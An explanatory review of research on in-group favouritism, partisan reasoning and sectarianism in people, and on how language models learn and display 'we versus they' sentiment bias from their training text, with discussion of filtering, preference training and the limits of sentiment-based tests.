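# Training AI models against in-group and sectarian bias: methods, evidence and limits

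## In-group favouritism and partisan reasoning in people

In-group bias is the tendency to treat or judge members of one's own group (the in-group) better than members of other groups (out-groups) solely because of their membership. Psychologists have found it in nations, religions and political parties, and in teams created minutes earlier for an experiment. Partisan reasoning is a related habit of judging evidence by whether it helps one's own political side. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text written by people with these habits and reproduce some of the same patterns. Developers and researchers try to train these patterns out. Whether they succeed depends on exactly what the bias is, and most of the evidence about that comes from experiments on people.

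### The minimal group experiments

Until about 1970, the leading explanation of hostility between groups was competition. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif had set groups of boys against each other at holiday camps and watched friendships dissolve. He concluded that groups fight when they want things only one of them can have. Henri Tajfel, at the University of Bristol, wondered how much hostility would remain without the conflict. He set out to create groups with no history, quarrels, meetings or shared interests, which are now known as minimal groups.

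According to Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments*, the first experiment involved sixty-four Bristol schoolboys aged fourteen and fifteen, in groups of eight. They came from one school and already knew each other. The boys guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, and the experimenters then told each boy privately that he belonged with the people who guess too high or with those who guess too low. The experimenters had actually assigned these labels at random. In a later round, forty-eight boys looked at pairs of unsigned abstract paintings and said which they liked better. The experimenters then told each boy that he was in the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group", but again they had assigned the groups at random.

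Each boy then worked alone in a cubicle with a booklet. On every page, he chose rewards for two other boys for taking part, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could never award anything to himself. Each point was worth a tenth of a penny, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel discrimination between social groups study*.

Each boy had to pick one column from a printed grid, or matrix, in which the top figure went to one recipient and the bottom figure to the other. Brown (1995), in *Prejudice*, reproduces two of these matrices. The simpler one starts at 18 points for a Klee boy and 5 for a Kandinsky boy, goes on to 17 and 6, and ends at 5 and 18. Every column adds up to 23, so the choice affects only how the points are divided. Boys in the Klee group chose, on average, somewhere between 14/9 and 13/10, which clearly favoured their own group, but by much less than the 18/5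 they could have chosen.

The other matrix is cleverer, because its columns do not add up to the same total. It starts at 19 points for the Kandinsky boy and 25 for the Klee boy. At each step the Kandinsky figure drops by one and the Klee figure by two, until they reach 7 and 1. Four of the thirteen columns show the choice that faced a boy in the Kandinsky group:

| To own group (Kandinsky) | To other group (Klee) | Own group's lead | Total paid out |
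|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 12 | 11 | +1 | 23 |
| 7 | 1 | +6 | 8 |

In each pair of points, the first number goes to a boy in the chooser's own group (here Kandinsky) and the second to a boy in the other group (Klee). A boy who wants the most for his own group, or the most for both groups together, picks 19/25. One who cares only about equality picks 13/13, and one who wants his group as far ahead as possible picks 7/1, though his own group's member then gets twelve points fewer than at 19/25. The average choice lay between 13/13 and 12/11. Choosing 12/11 puts the in-group one point ahead, but the Kandinsky boy gets seven points fewer than at 19/25 and the Klee boy fourteen fewer, so the experimenters keep 21 more points.

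This is easy to overstate, because six of the seven lost points come from choosing an equal split, which a fair-minded boy would also do. Only the last step, from 13/13 to 12/11, puts the in-group ahead, and it takes one point from the in-group and two from the out-group. A wish to be ahead can still be inferred because the boys saw each matrix twice, the second time with the group labels swapped. In the swapped version, the column with the highest total also gives the boy's own group the most money and its biggest lead, so only fairness pulls him away from that end. Fairness pulls him towards the middle in both versions, so the distance between his two answers measures how much he cares about being ahead.

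*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) reported that boys favoured their own group although neither self-interest nor earlier hostility could have led them to do so. Reviewing later work, *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) concluded that fairness was also an influential strategy, but that when people did favour their own group, they cared more about its lead over the other group than about the amount it received. Sherif's account of competition over scarce goods cannot explain this, because nothing was scarce and the boys accepted less money for their own group to widen its lead.

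An obvious objection is that the boys were trying to please the experimenters. A boy who is told he is in the Klee group, then asked to divide money between a Klee member and a Kandinsky member, may well guess what is wanted. Tajfel and Turner had two replies. First, when researchers questioned participants afterwards, only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and they did not always act on it. Second, even if a mere hint of groups is enough to make people compete, the same hint could just as well have prompted them to share equally or to cooperate to get as much money as possible from the experimenters, so the ease with which they compete still needs explaining. The second reply is stronger, but accepting it means conceding that the experiment may show what people think groups are for as much as what they feel about them.

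In 1973, Billig and Tajfel tested another possible explanation, that boys favoured those who shared their taste in painting, by telling participants that chance had decided the groups. The favouritism persisted. By the mid-1990s, Brown had counted more than twenty replications in several countries. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas point out in *Minimal Group Effect* that most of the people in these studies were students in rich Western countries. They also describe a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found the favouritism in all twenty countries it covered, though its strength varied a good deal between societies. An earlier comparison found more of it in Americans than in Japanese.

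### Valued identity or expected return

Tajfel and Turner proposed social identity theory to explain why people favour one stranger over another because of a group label. The theory assumes that people want to think well of themselves, that their self-image comes partly from the groups they belong to, and that a group is good or bad only by comparison with other groups. Therefore, they argued, people will look for comparisons that favour their own group and create a difference where they find none. In the Klee and Kandinsky experiment, the groups could differ only in money, so participants had a reason to put their own group ahead even when that meant their group received less.

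Turner tested the idea against self-interest, where it ought to be weakest. He had people divide money or points between themselves and an anonymous other person, and they kept relatively less for themselves when the other person shared their meaningless label. Turner and Brown then had children divide payments between their own group and out-groups, only some of which the experimenters had made relevant for comparison with the children's own performance. The children discriminated more against the relevant out-groups, whereas someone interested only in the money would have treated both kinds alike.

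The rival explanation gives identity a smaller role. People may favour their own group because they expect favours in return. Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues in Japan argued that most people follow a rule of thumb in any group setting, which is to be generous to fellow members because a good reputation in the group brings benefits later. The rule is useless in a laboratory, where nobody will meet again. But failing to earn a reputation when it matters is a worse mistake than giving away a little money when it doesn't, so people apply the rule by default.

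The two accounts make different predictions when a player knows that his partner is also in the Klee group, but the partner does not know which group the player is in. The player still has the same label, and presumably whatever identity he draws from it, but he has no reason to expect special treatment. When Jin and Yamagishi ran this version in 1997, the favouritism disappeared.

In *Social exchange and solidarity*, Yamagishi and Mifune (2009) repeated the test with 133 first-year students at Hokkaido University, in single-sex groups. Each student received 100 yen, about a US dollar, and decided how much to give to a partner, who made the same decision at the same time. The experimenters doubled each gift. In some rounds the student did not know the partner's group, which gave a baseline for the student's general generosity. When both players knew both groups, men gave fellow members about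 14 yen more than their baseline and out-group members about 2 yen more. Women gave fellow members about 10 yen more than their baseline and out-group members essentially nothing more. When the partner did not know the student's group, neither men nor women expected anything extra from their own group. The women's favouritism fell to zero, but the men still showed some. The reciprocity account therefore explained all of the women's behaviour here but only part of the men's. Yamagishi and Mifune suspected that all-male groups triggered an older disposition towards solidarity among men.

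A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so it provides better evidence on the dispute than any single laboratory. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined experiments in which people could give up something to benefit someone else. Overall, people cooperated more with in-group members, with an effect size of d = 0.32. The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and 0.32 is small to medium. At this effect size, a randomly chosen decision towards an in-group partner would be more generous than a randomly chosen decision towards an out-group partner about 59% of the time.

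The effect varied with the type of game. It was 0.19 in games where the partner could do nothing in return, such as one player dividing a sum with another, and 0.42 in games where each player's result depended on the other's choice. It was also larger when both players knew who belonged to which group, and when they moved at the same time, so that each had to guess what the other would do. Yamagishi's account predicts this pattern, but it does not easily explain why some favouritism remains when the partner cannot return it. It also has trouble explaining the matrix choices, because a boy who hopes for favours from fellow Kandinskys has no reason to give them 12 points instead of 19 just so that a Klee gets 11. Expected return seems to account for more of the favouritism, and the wish to come out ahead for the rest. Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation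 in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, still describe the role of expected cooperation as elusive. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran minimal group experiments on AI agents, which raise a similar question about how much a group label alone affects behaviour.

### Love of one's own and hatred of others

None of these experiments shows that people dislike the other group, though researchers long assumed that people who favour their own group must also dislike others. In 1906, the sociologist William Sumner thought that loyalty to one's own group and contempt for outsiders had the same cause, and for decades psychologists used measures of one as if they measured the other.

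Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that in-group favouritism and hostility to outsiders are separate. Her best evidence came from her survey with Donald Campbell of thirty ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost all the groups rated themselves above all the others on qualities such as honesty, friendliness and trustworthiness. But the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was essentially zero, when it should have been positive if pride and hostility went together. One interviewee said, "we have our ways and they have their ways."

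Later experiments mostly support her view. Balliet and colleagues concluded that people cooperate more with insiders than with outsiders because they favour insiders, and that derogating outsiders contributes little. Yamagishi and Mifune expected men to show spite towards the out-group, but neither men nor women gave out-group members significantly less than they gave partners whose group was unknown. Women who gave more to their own group also gave more to the other group, and so did men when their partners did not know which group the men belonged to.

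Brewer also argued that the bias in minimal groups nearly disappears when people hand out penalties instead of rewards, so they seem willing to help their own group but reluctant to harm others. The evidence is mixed. Tajfel and colleagues had reported favouritism in penalties as well as rewards in 1971, and a meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, which Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise, found that later studies were divided. Tajfel and Turner's review also reports that participants chose lower totals for two out-group members than for two in-group members, even though higher totals would have taken nothing from the in-group. This could be described as a mere absence of favour, but it is close to ill will.

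Brewer described how attachment to one's own group can turn into hostility toward others. As a group grows, its customs become a moral order, and if members regard that order as absolute, they see people who live by other rules as worse instead of merely different. This contempt can last for generations without violence because people avoid those they despise, but it becomes dangerous when the two groups are about to mix. Threat adds to the hostility. Duckitt and Mphuthing found in South Africa that Black Africans who identified more strongly with their own group thought worse of Afrikaners, with whom they were in open political conflict, but no worse of English-speaking whites. So where people see a conflict, love of their own group does go together with hatred of the other, as Sumner thought. Brewer also doubted the usual remedy of giving rival groups a common goal, because having to depend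 on people they distrust can deepen that distrust.

Favouritism and hostility call for different remedies, and favouritism can do harm without any hostility. If an employer with ten jobs to fill saves eight for people like himself, other applicants are shut out of those eight jobs whether or not he dislikes them.

### Partisan reasoning

Group membership also affects what people believe. *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) follows the psychologist Peter Ditto and his colleagues in defining partisan bias as the inclination to interpret events, arguments and evidence in ways that favour one's own political group.

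The best-known account of why people do this is the legal scholar Dan Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition. An ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, and being mistaken does him no harm. But if his friends, colleagues and fellow churchgoers treat that opinion as a sign of membership, disagreeing with them may harm him a great deal. It is therefore sensible for him to read the evidence in whatever way keeps him in good standing, even if the public cannot agree on facts when everyone does this. Kahan thinks the social pressure affects the reasoning itself, unlike the conformity of someone who goes along with a majority while privately knowing better. If people do use their reasoning to protect their standing, those who reason best should be the most able to interpret evidence in their group's favour.

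Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic tested the corollary in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), with 1,111 American adults. Some of them read about a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse; of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since 84 per cent of them improved, compared with 75 per cent of those who used it, but the large number 223 makes the cream look good. Other participants saw the same four numbers under headings that sorted cities by whether they had banned carrying concealed handguns in public and whether crime had gone down or up. The experimenters switched the headings for half the participants, so that the right answer was that the ban worked in one version and that it did not in the other.

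When the problem was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better, and politics made no difference. When it was about handguns, partisans were more likely to find the right answer if it suited their side. This gap was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan thought highly numerate people accepted the tempting wrong answer when they liked it, and went on to do the division when they did not.

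*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2019) compared partisan bias in liberals and conservatives by pooling 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In each, people judged information that was identical except for which side it favoured. They judged it more favourably when it supported their own side, with an average correlation of 0.245 (a d of about 0.5). The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference too small to draw conclusions from. Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed this apparent symmetry, partly because other research has found conservatives to be more dogmatic. That may be so, but dogmatism is different from applying double standards to matched information, which the two sides seem to do to much the same degree.

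Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that most of these experiments cannot show whether such a double standard is *motivated*. An experimenter can randomly assign the evidence people see but not their politics, and people with different politics also tend to start with different beliefs. Democrats and Republicans want different things to be true about guns, but they also already believe different things about them. It is rational to trust a study less when you have good reason to doubt its result.

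Two people with no loyalty to a side and no wish to believe anything can still look partisan in the data, because their prior beliefs affect how they judge a study. Suppose Anne and Bob both think a study is equally likely to be sound, and so right nine times in ten, or worthless, and so right half the time. The study reports that handgun bans cut crime. Anne already thought there was an 80 per cent chance that they do. For her, a sound study had a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of giving this result, and a worthless one 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, her confidence that the study is sound rises from 50 per cent to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or 60 per cent. Bob thought there was only a 20 per cent chance that bans cut crime. For him, the probability of a sound study giving this result was 0.26, so the same rule lowers his confidence in the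 study to 34 per cent.

*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies that measured people's prior beliefs about the issue and controlled for them statistically. Political identity still had a direct effect. Contrary to Kahan's corollary, cleverer people relied more on their prior beliefs, but there was no sign that they relied more on their party. Attempts to repeat the handgun experiment point in a similar direction. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues in 2021 left the effect of numeracy in doubt, and in 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Overall, the double standard is real and about equally common on both sides, but some of it is ordinary inference from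 different prior beliefs, and the claim that intelligence makes it worse has not held up well.

### Political sectarianism

People can apply a double standard to evidence without being hostile to their opponents. *Political Sectarianism in America* (Finkel et al., 2020) describes that hostility with a term borrowed from religion. It defines political sectarianism as a combination of othering (seeing supporters of the opposing party as essentially different from oneself, or alien), aversion (disliking and distrusting them) and moralization (seeing them as wicked). Each is bearable on its own, but Finkel and colleagues argue that the combination is dangerous because compromise with an opponent who is alien, untrustworthy and wicked looks like treason.

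They also thought that the balance Brewer described had shifted in American politics. Surveys have long asked Americans to rate the parties on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0, very cold, to 100. Warmth towards one's own party has changed little since the 1970s, but warmth towards the other party has fallen from 48 degrees, close to indifference, to 20. Hatred of the out-group has grown without a matching growth in love of the in-group. The minimal group experiments do not produce this pattern, and the boys in them had no moral order to defend and no reason to fear the other group.

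Religious sectarianism has the same three parts: aversion, moralization and othering. All three appear, in about that order, in an interview Brown quotes from 1992, a time of unrest in several Indian cities. A middle-class Hindu said that the Muslims who had stayed in India after partition were mostly not very intelligent, that they ran the underworld in Bombay, and that they put their religion before their country. Which division people fight over depends on where they live. In a study of Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh that Brown also describes, people thought well of those who shared their religion and poorly of those who did not, and sharing a nationality or language made little difference. But Iranians and Iraqis killed each other in large numbers in the 1980s, even though most people in both countries were Muslim.

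### When partiality is a mistake

Some preference for one's own group is sound inference rather than a fault. Brewer argues that in-groups exist because people need help from others to survive but cannot help everyone, so they extend trust within a boundary where others are likely to return it. A person who correctly expects more cooperation from fellow members has made no error. It is also reasonable for a voter to trust a newspaper from her own side because it has usually been right on matters she could check, and for a reader to want better evidence for a surprising claim than for an expected one.

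Such inferences go wrong when people hold on to them after better information has arrived. In the 1980s two young men, one Black and one white, called ten minutes apart about the same flat in Bristol, each with a hidden camera; Brown opens his book with the transcript. The landlord told the Black man, Geoff Small, that he would let him know. He then told the white man that he could probably have the flat, and explained that Small was a nice enough chap but "might create problems". He might have described this as a forecast. But he had met Small and liked him, and he let the colour of the man's skin outweigh everything he had seen for himself. (That a forecast about a group happened to be accurate would not make it fair to refuse a particular man a home on the strength of it, either.)

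Loyalty is different again because it involves no factual claim. A father who pays for only his own daughter's piano lessons is not mistaken about anything, but he would be if he concluded without evidence that she is the best pianist in the school. Loyalty can justify, within limits, what people do for each other, but not beliefs that the evidence doesn't support. In some roles, people also give up acting on loyalty. The same father may not judge a piano competition that his daughter enters. Judges, examiners and election officials have agreed to act as if they had no side, and the people who deal with them rely on it.

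A useful test is to change only the label, for example by giving the same study the opposite result, giving the same applicant a different surname, or attributing the same request to the other party. If the verdict changes, the change needs an explanation, which can be innocent, as the example of Anne and Bob shows. It is not innocent when the label has no bearing on the question, or when the person answering holds a role that rules out loyalty to a side. The label has no bearing on the arithmetic of the handgun table, because 84 per cent is more than 75 per cent whatever one thinks about guns.

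### How a language model is made

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They give it an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet, and have it repeatedly guess the next word or piece of a word. After each guess, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to make the right continuation more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in the same style, including a sermon or a partisan rant, but it is not much use for answering questions. In instruction tuning, developers then train it on examples of requests paired with good answers until it responds to a request instead of continuing it. In preference training, the next stage, people or another model compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers use thousands of these judgements to make the preferred kind of answer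 more likely. Prama and colleagues describe the most common version, in which a separate reward model learns to predict the judgements and its scores guide the training. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Bias can enter at each stage, first from the people who wrote the original text, then from those who wrote the example answers, and finally from whoever decided which answers were better.

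## How language models learn "us" and "them" from text

People write a great deal about their own side and about others, and a base model learns to continue what they write, whether it is fair or spiteful. The commentary *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* points out that this first stage of training, called pretraining, takes no account of whether the text is true. So if people usually write kinder words after "we" than after "they", a model that predicts text well should too.

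### Finishing "We are" and "They are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues tested this on 77 models in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024). They gave each model the words "We are" or "They are" and let it finish the sentence, until they had 1,000 usable sentences of each kind. They threw out very short sentences and near-repeats, which made up 40 to 70 per cent of the raw output. One version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, described "us" as a group of talented young people, while OPT-IML completed "They are" with an obscene insult.

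A separate sentiment classifier then labelled every sentence positive, neutral or negative. This classifier was a version of RoBERTa, an older language model, that its developers had trained on tweets and then specifically to recognise sentiment. Ten other ways of scoring sentiment gave broadly similar results. Hu and colleagues use "in-group solidarity" to mean a model's extra positivity after "We are", and "out-group hostility" to mean its extra negativity after "They are".

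They measured both with odds ratios, adjusted for sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. Across the 56 models that could continue the bare words, most of them base models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are" than after "They are", an odds ratio of 1.93. If 300 of a model's 1,000 "They are" sentences were positive, the odds would be 300 to 700, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.93 gives odds of 0.83 for "We are", or about 453 positive sentences in 1,000. That is about 51 per cent more positive sentences, although the paper describes the result as "93% more likely". The odds of a negative sentence were 115 per cent higher after "They are". If 200 of 1,000 "We are" sentences were negative, about 350 of 1,000 "They are" sentences would be.

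Of the 56 models, 52 showed in-group solidarity and 50 showed out-group hostility. Larger models were no less biased than smaller ones from the same family, and were very slightly more hostile to out-groups.

For a human baseline, Hu and colleagues took sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" from four large collections of web text that developers use for pretraining. The odds of a positive sentence were 68 per cent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 70 per cent higher after "They are". The preprint, which covered 56 models, gives 69 per cent instead of 70, but its other odds figures are the same. With the starting points used above, people would write about 419 positive "We are" sentences, compared with the models' 453, and 298 negative "They are" sentences, compared with the models' 350.

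The models therefore have roughly the bias of the text they learn from, and somewhat more hostility. Hostility was so high in nine models that Hu and colleagues plotted them separately, and these nine help to explain the higher pooled figure. Individually, 44 models did not differ significantly from the human average on solidarity, and 42 did not on hostility. But a test on a few thousand sentences can easily miss a moderate difference, so some of these models may still differ from the average.

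Chatbots were harder to test. When GPT-4 was given only the words "We are", it usually replied that the message seemed to be cut off. When asked to finish the sentence, it repeatedly wrote that "we" were ready to tackle any challenge. Hu and colleagues got more varied answers by putting a random sentence from the web before the request. With this prompt, the instruction-tuned models had lower odds ratios, mostly below 2, and several had no significant bias. In comparisons within model families, instruction tuning reduced hostility but not solidarity, while preference training reduced both.

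However, the preference-trained models had a longer prompt than the base models they were compared with. A few models could handle both prompts, and changing only the prompt lowered both biases in AI21's Jurassic-2 but raised them in Google's text-bison. The prompt may therefore explain some of the improvement that Hu and colleagues attribute to preference training.

The researchers also studied ordinary use, in 25,395 sentences from two public collections of conversations with chatbots. In the chatbots' sentences, the odds of positive wording were 80 per cent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of negative wording were 57 per cent higher after "They are". In the users' sentences, the figures were 86 and 158 per cent. The users' wording was therefore more hostile than the chatbots', and may have caused some of the hostility in the chatbots' replies, for example when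 a user asked for help writing an angry letter.

The pattern also appears in Chinese, but it can be much weaker. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, ran a similar test in Mandarin on ten Chinese models, using eight sentence openings and 240 social groups. Nearly all the models showed the expected bias, but many of the odds ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.2, a model that wrote 300 positive sentences out of 1,000 starting with "They are" would write only about 340 out of 1,000 starting with "We are". The base models were again more biased than the instruction-tuned ones, and the base models' bias came more from negative sentences about "them" than from positive sentences about "us". In Chinese conversations with ChatGPT, Liu and colleagues found almost no bias in what users wrote and a clear bias in the replies, which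 is the reverse of the English result. It is hard to say which result is more typical, because neither set of users represents the public.

### Training on partisan tweets, and filtering them

A resemblance between models and web text does not prove that the text causes the bias. To test whether it does, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned twelve models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. The models were trained to predict text, as in pretraining, without example answers or preference data.

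Before training on the partisan tweets, the odds of a positive sentence were 86 per cent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 83 per cent higher after "They are" (82 in the preprint). After training, the odds were 361 and 550 per cent higher. If 200 of 1,000 "We are" sentences were negative both times, the number of negative sentences among 1,000 beginning "They are" would rise from about 314 to about 619. The smallest GPT-2 generated text calling "them" the evil Democrats who had failed America after training on Republican tweets, and as despicable as Trump supporters after training on Democratic ones.

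Training on the tweets made every kind of sentence less positive, so part of the change might come from Twitter's generally negative tone rather than from anything about groups. The obvious check would have been to train a model on non-partisan tweets, which Hu and colleagues did not do. Their next experiment partly makes up for this. They searched the tweets for sentences containing words such as "we" or "they" and scored those sentences with VADER, a tool that rates sentiment from a list of words. They then trained the smallest GPT-2 seven separate times, once on all the tweets and six times with some sentences removed. In three of those six runs, they removed half of the positive "we" sentences, half of the negative "they" sentences, or half of both. In the other three, they removed all of the positive "we" sentences, all of the negative "they" sentences, or all of both.

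Removing half made little difference. Removing all of one kind reduced the bias further, and removing all of both kinds brought it down to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, with in-group solidarity almost gone. Because the remaining tweets were still partisan, this is good evidence that the sentences Hu and colleagues removed caused most of the rise in bias, and that developers who fine-tune a model on heated text can avoid much of the damage by filtering it.

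This is much weaker evidence that filtering would produce an unbiased model in the first place. The model Hu and colleagues used to test filtering has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, which was already old at the time of the study. It had also learned from unfiltered web pages before it was trained on any tweets. A return to the original level of bias means that the filtered tweets added little bias. Only the further drop in solidarity suggests that they removed some existing bias. Hu and colleagues thought that cleaning the pretraining text would probably reduce the bias further, but they did not pretrain a model on clean text because of the cost.

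The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the filter removes positive sentences about "us" and negative ones about "them", and the test then counts the same kinds of sentences. A model that has seen fewer of them will write fewer. The experiment did not test whether the model would also be fairer when it compares two job applicants. The filter also works only if it removes almost all such sentences, so at the scale of pretraining it would delete wedding speeches and victims' complaints along with the abuse. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this tension between reducing bias and keeping a faithful record of different viewpoints.

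### Political slant in the training text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and had two other language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, about 5 per cent of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The example answers and preference pairs that OLMo 3's developers used after pretraining contained less political material, but the left-leaning majority was larger, at about 6.3 to one and 4.5 to one respectively. The labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

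Ceron and colleagues then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each worded in 72 ways. Across eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare, the models' positions closely matched those of their training documents (average correlation 0.88). Most of the base models, which had not yet been trained how to answer, already leaned the same way as their data.

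Ceron and colleagues call this only an association. The four pretraining collections also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model's opinions would match another model's training data nearly as well as its own. This makes it hard to tell whether its own data shaped them. The similarity also suggests that the usual filtering of spam and badly written pages leaves a collection's political leaning largely unchanged.

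An experiment offers better evidence of cause. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that the training data of language models contains material scripted or coordinated by the Chinese state. When they continued the pretraining of an open model on such material, its answers about China's institutions and leaders became more favourable. They also found that commercial models answered the same questions about those institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. As with the partisan tweets, the experiment added slanted text to an already trained model, so it does not show what leaving such text out from the beginning would do.

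Political slant is also different from hostility between groups. An essay in favour of free childcare leans left without insulting anybody. A collection with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing rants would be politically balanced but still hostile. Removing one from the training text does not necessarily remove the other.

### Newer models and political personas

Most of the models Hu and colleagues tested are now several generations old. In 2025, Prama and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1, Grok-3.0, Gemma-2.0 and Llama-3.1. They scored the results differently, by asking GPT-4.1 to rate each sentence from 0, for no bias between "us" and "them", to 100, for the strongest favouritism or hostility. On a sample of 500 sentences, GPT-4.1's ratings differed from those of human annotators by 12.6 points on average, and the ratings of the other four models they tried as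 judges differed more.

They also gave the models personas by telling them to consider themselves a liberal or a conservative in American politics. The table shows average scores for four of the five models and for OLMoE, a small open model that Prama and colleagues tested separately.

| Model | "We are", no persona | "They are", no persona | "They are", liberal persona | "They are", conservative persona |
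|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.8 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok-3.0 | 69.6 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |
| OLMoE | 20.0 | 12.7 | 20.1 | 22.1 |

Without a persona, Gemma scored 60.2 for "We are" and 63.3 for "They are". Three of the five larger models showed more favouritism than hostility, as people generally do, and two showed the opposite.

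Both personas made the larger models more hostile, and the conservative persona did so more than the liberal one. Favouritism also rose, often more under the liberal persona: Llama's "We are" score went from 53.1 to 92.2 as a liberal and 76.3 as a conservative. When Prama and colleagues told the models to aim their "They are" sentences at the opposing party, hostility went up by a further 8 or 9 per cent on average. (The same paper proposes a training method, ION, to bring such scores down.)

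Two earlier papers found similar effects of personas in opinions rather than sentiment. *I Am Not Them* (2024) gave ChatGPT various identities and had it answer surveys in six languages. The shift against out-groups was on average three times as large as the shift towards the in-group. *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024) measured how far GPT-4o agreed with statements from each American party. When the model took on a Republican identity, its agreement with Republican statements rose by 2.43 on the paper's scale, and its agreement with Democratic statements fell by slightly more, 2.97.

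A persona test measures how a model portrays partisans, though, not its ordinary behaviour. If a user asks for a conservative's opinion of liberals, a mild answer might be inaccurate. The results are more worrying if the model makes a party's supporters sound angrier than they are. None of the three papers shows whether this happens, because that would require scoring sentences from real liberals and conservatives in the same way.

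OLMoE is the exception in the table. Without a persona, its scores were 71 and 78 per cent below the average of the other models. Both personas raised its hostility by more than half, though it stayed far below that of the larger models. The conservative persona also doubled its "We are" score to 41.5. Its "We are" scores with the liberal persona and with no persona are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. Prama and colleagues attribute OLMoE's low scores to its training text, which they describe as entirely factual and specialised, with no social media.

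This explanation would fit the experiment with partisan tweets, but the comparison shows only a correlation. OLMoE is also much smaller than models such as GPT-4.1 and had different training after pretraining, and either difference could affect the sentences it writes. Prama and colleagues did not examine the other models' training data, most of which is secret. Their description of OLMoE's data is also doubtful. One of its main sources is DCLM, a collection that Ceron and colleagues list among documents scraped from the web, and web pages contain plenty of opinion. A fair test would be to pretrain two copies of the same model, one with social media and one without.

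### Whether these tests measure group bias

All of this assumes that a kind word after "we" shows favouritism and an unkind one after "they" shows hostility, but there are reasons to doubt that. "They" may not refer to an out-group. Some of the "They are" sentences that Prama and colleagues collected without a persona are about people growing tomatoes in their garden or the most beautiful creatures the speaker has ever seen. As for "we", much of the web consists of companies and charities describing themselves, and they often say they are proud or excited to announce something. A model that has learned to imitate an "About us" page will look loyal to its in-group even when no rival group is involved.

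Hu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They sorted sentences by topic and found that "We are" and "They are" sentences tended to cover different topics, but both biases remained largely the same when they controlled for this. They also prompted the smallest GPT-2 model with openings such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", which name the same group but change whether the speaker belongs to it. The odds ratios were similar to those for the bare pronouns. For this small model at least, this pattern therefore doesn't arise mainly because "they" can refer to things rather than people. The biases could still arise because people are polite about themselves, with the group having little to do with it.

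Sentiment is also a poor guide to attitude. "They are starving" is a negative sentence, but most people who write it feel sympathy. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a "We are" sentence apologises for an inconvenience, and the classifier marked it as negative. Liu and colleagues add that a sentence can be positive and still harmful, as when it praises women for being obedient. They therefore scored their Chinese sentences for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) as well as sentiment. Instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in sentiment while the gap in toxicity persisted, though the toxicity gap was small to begin with, at roughly 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues call both measures coarse.

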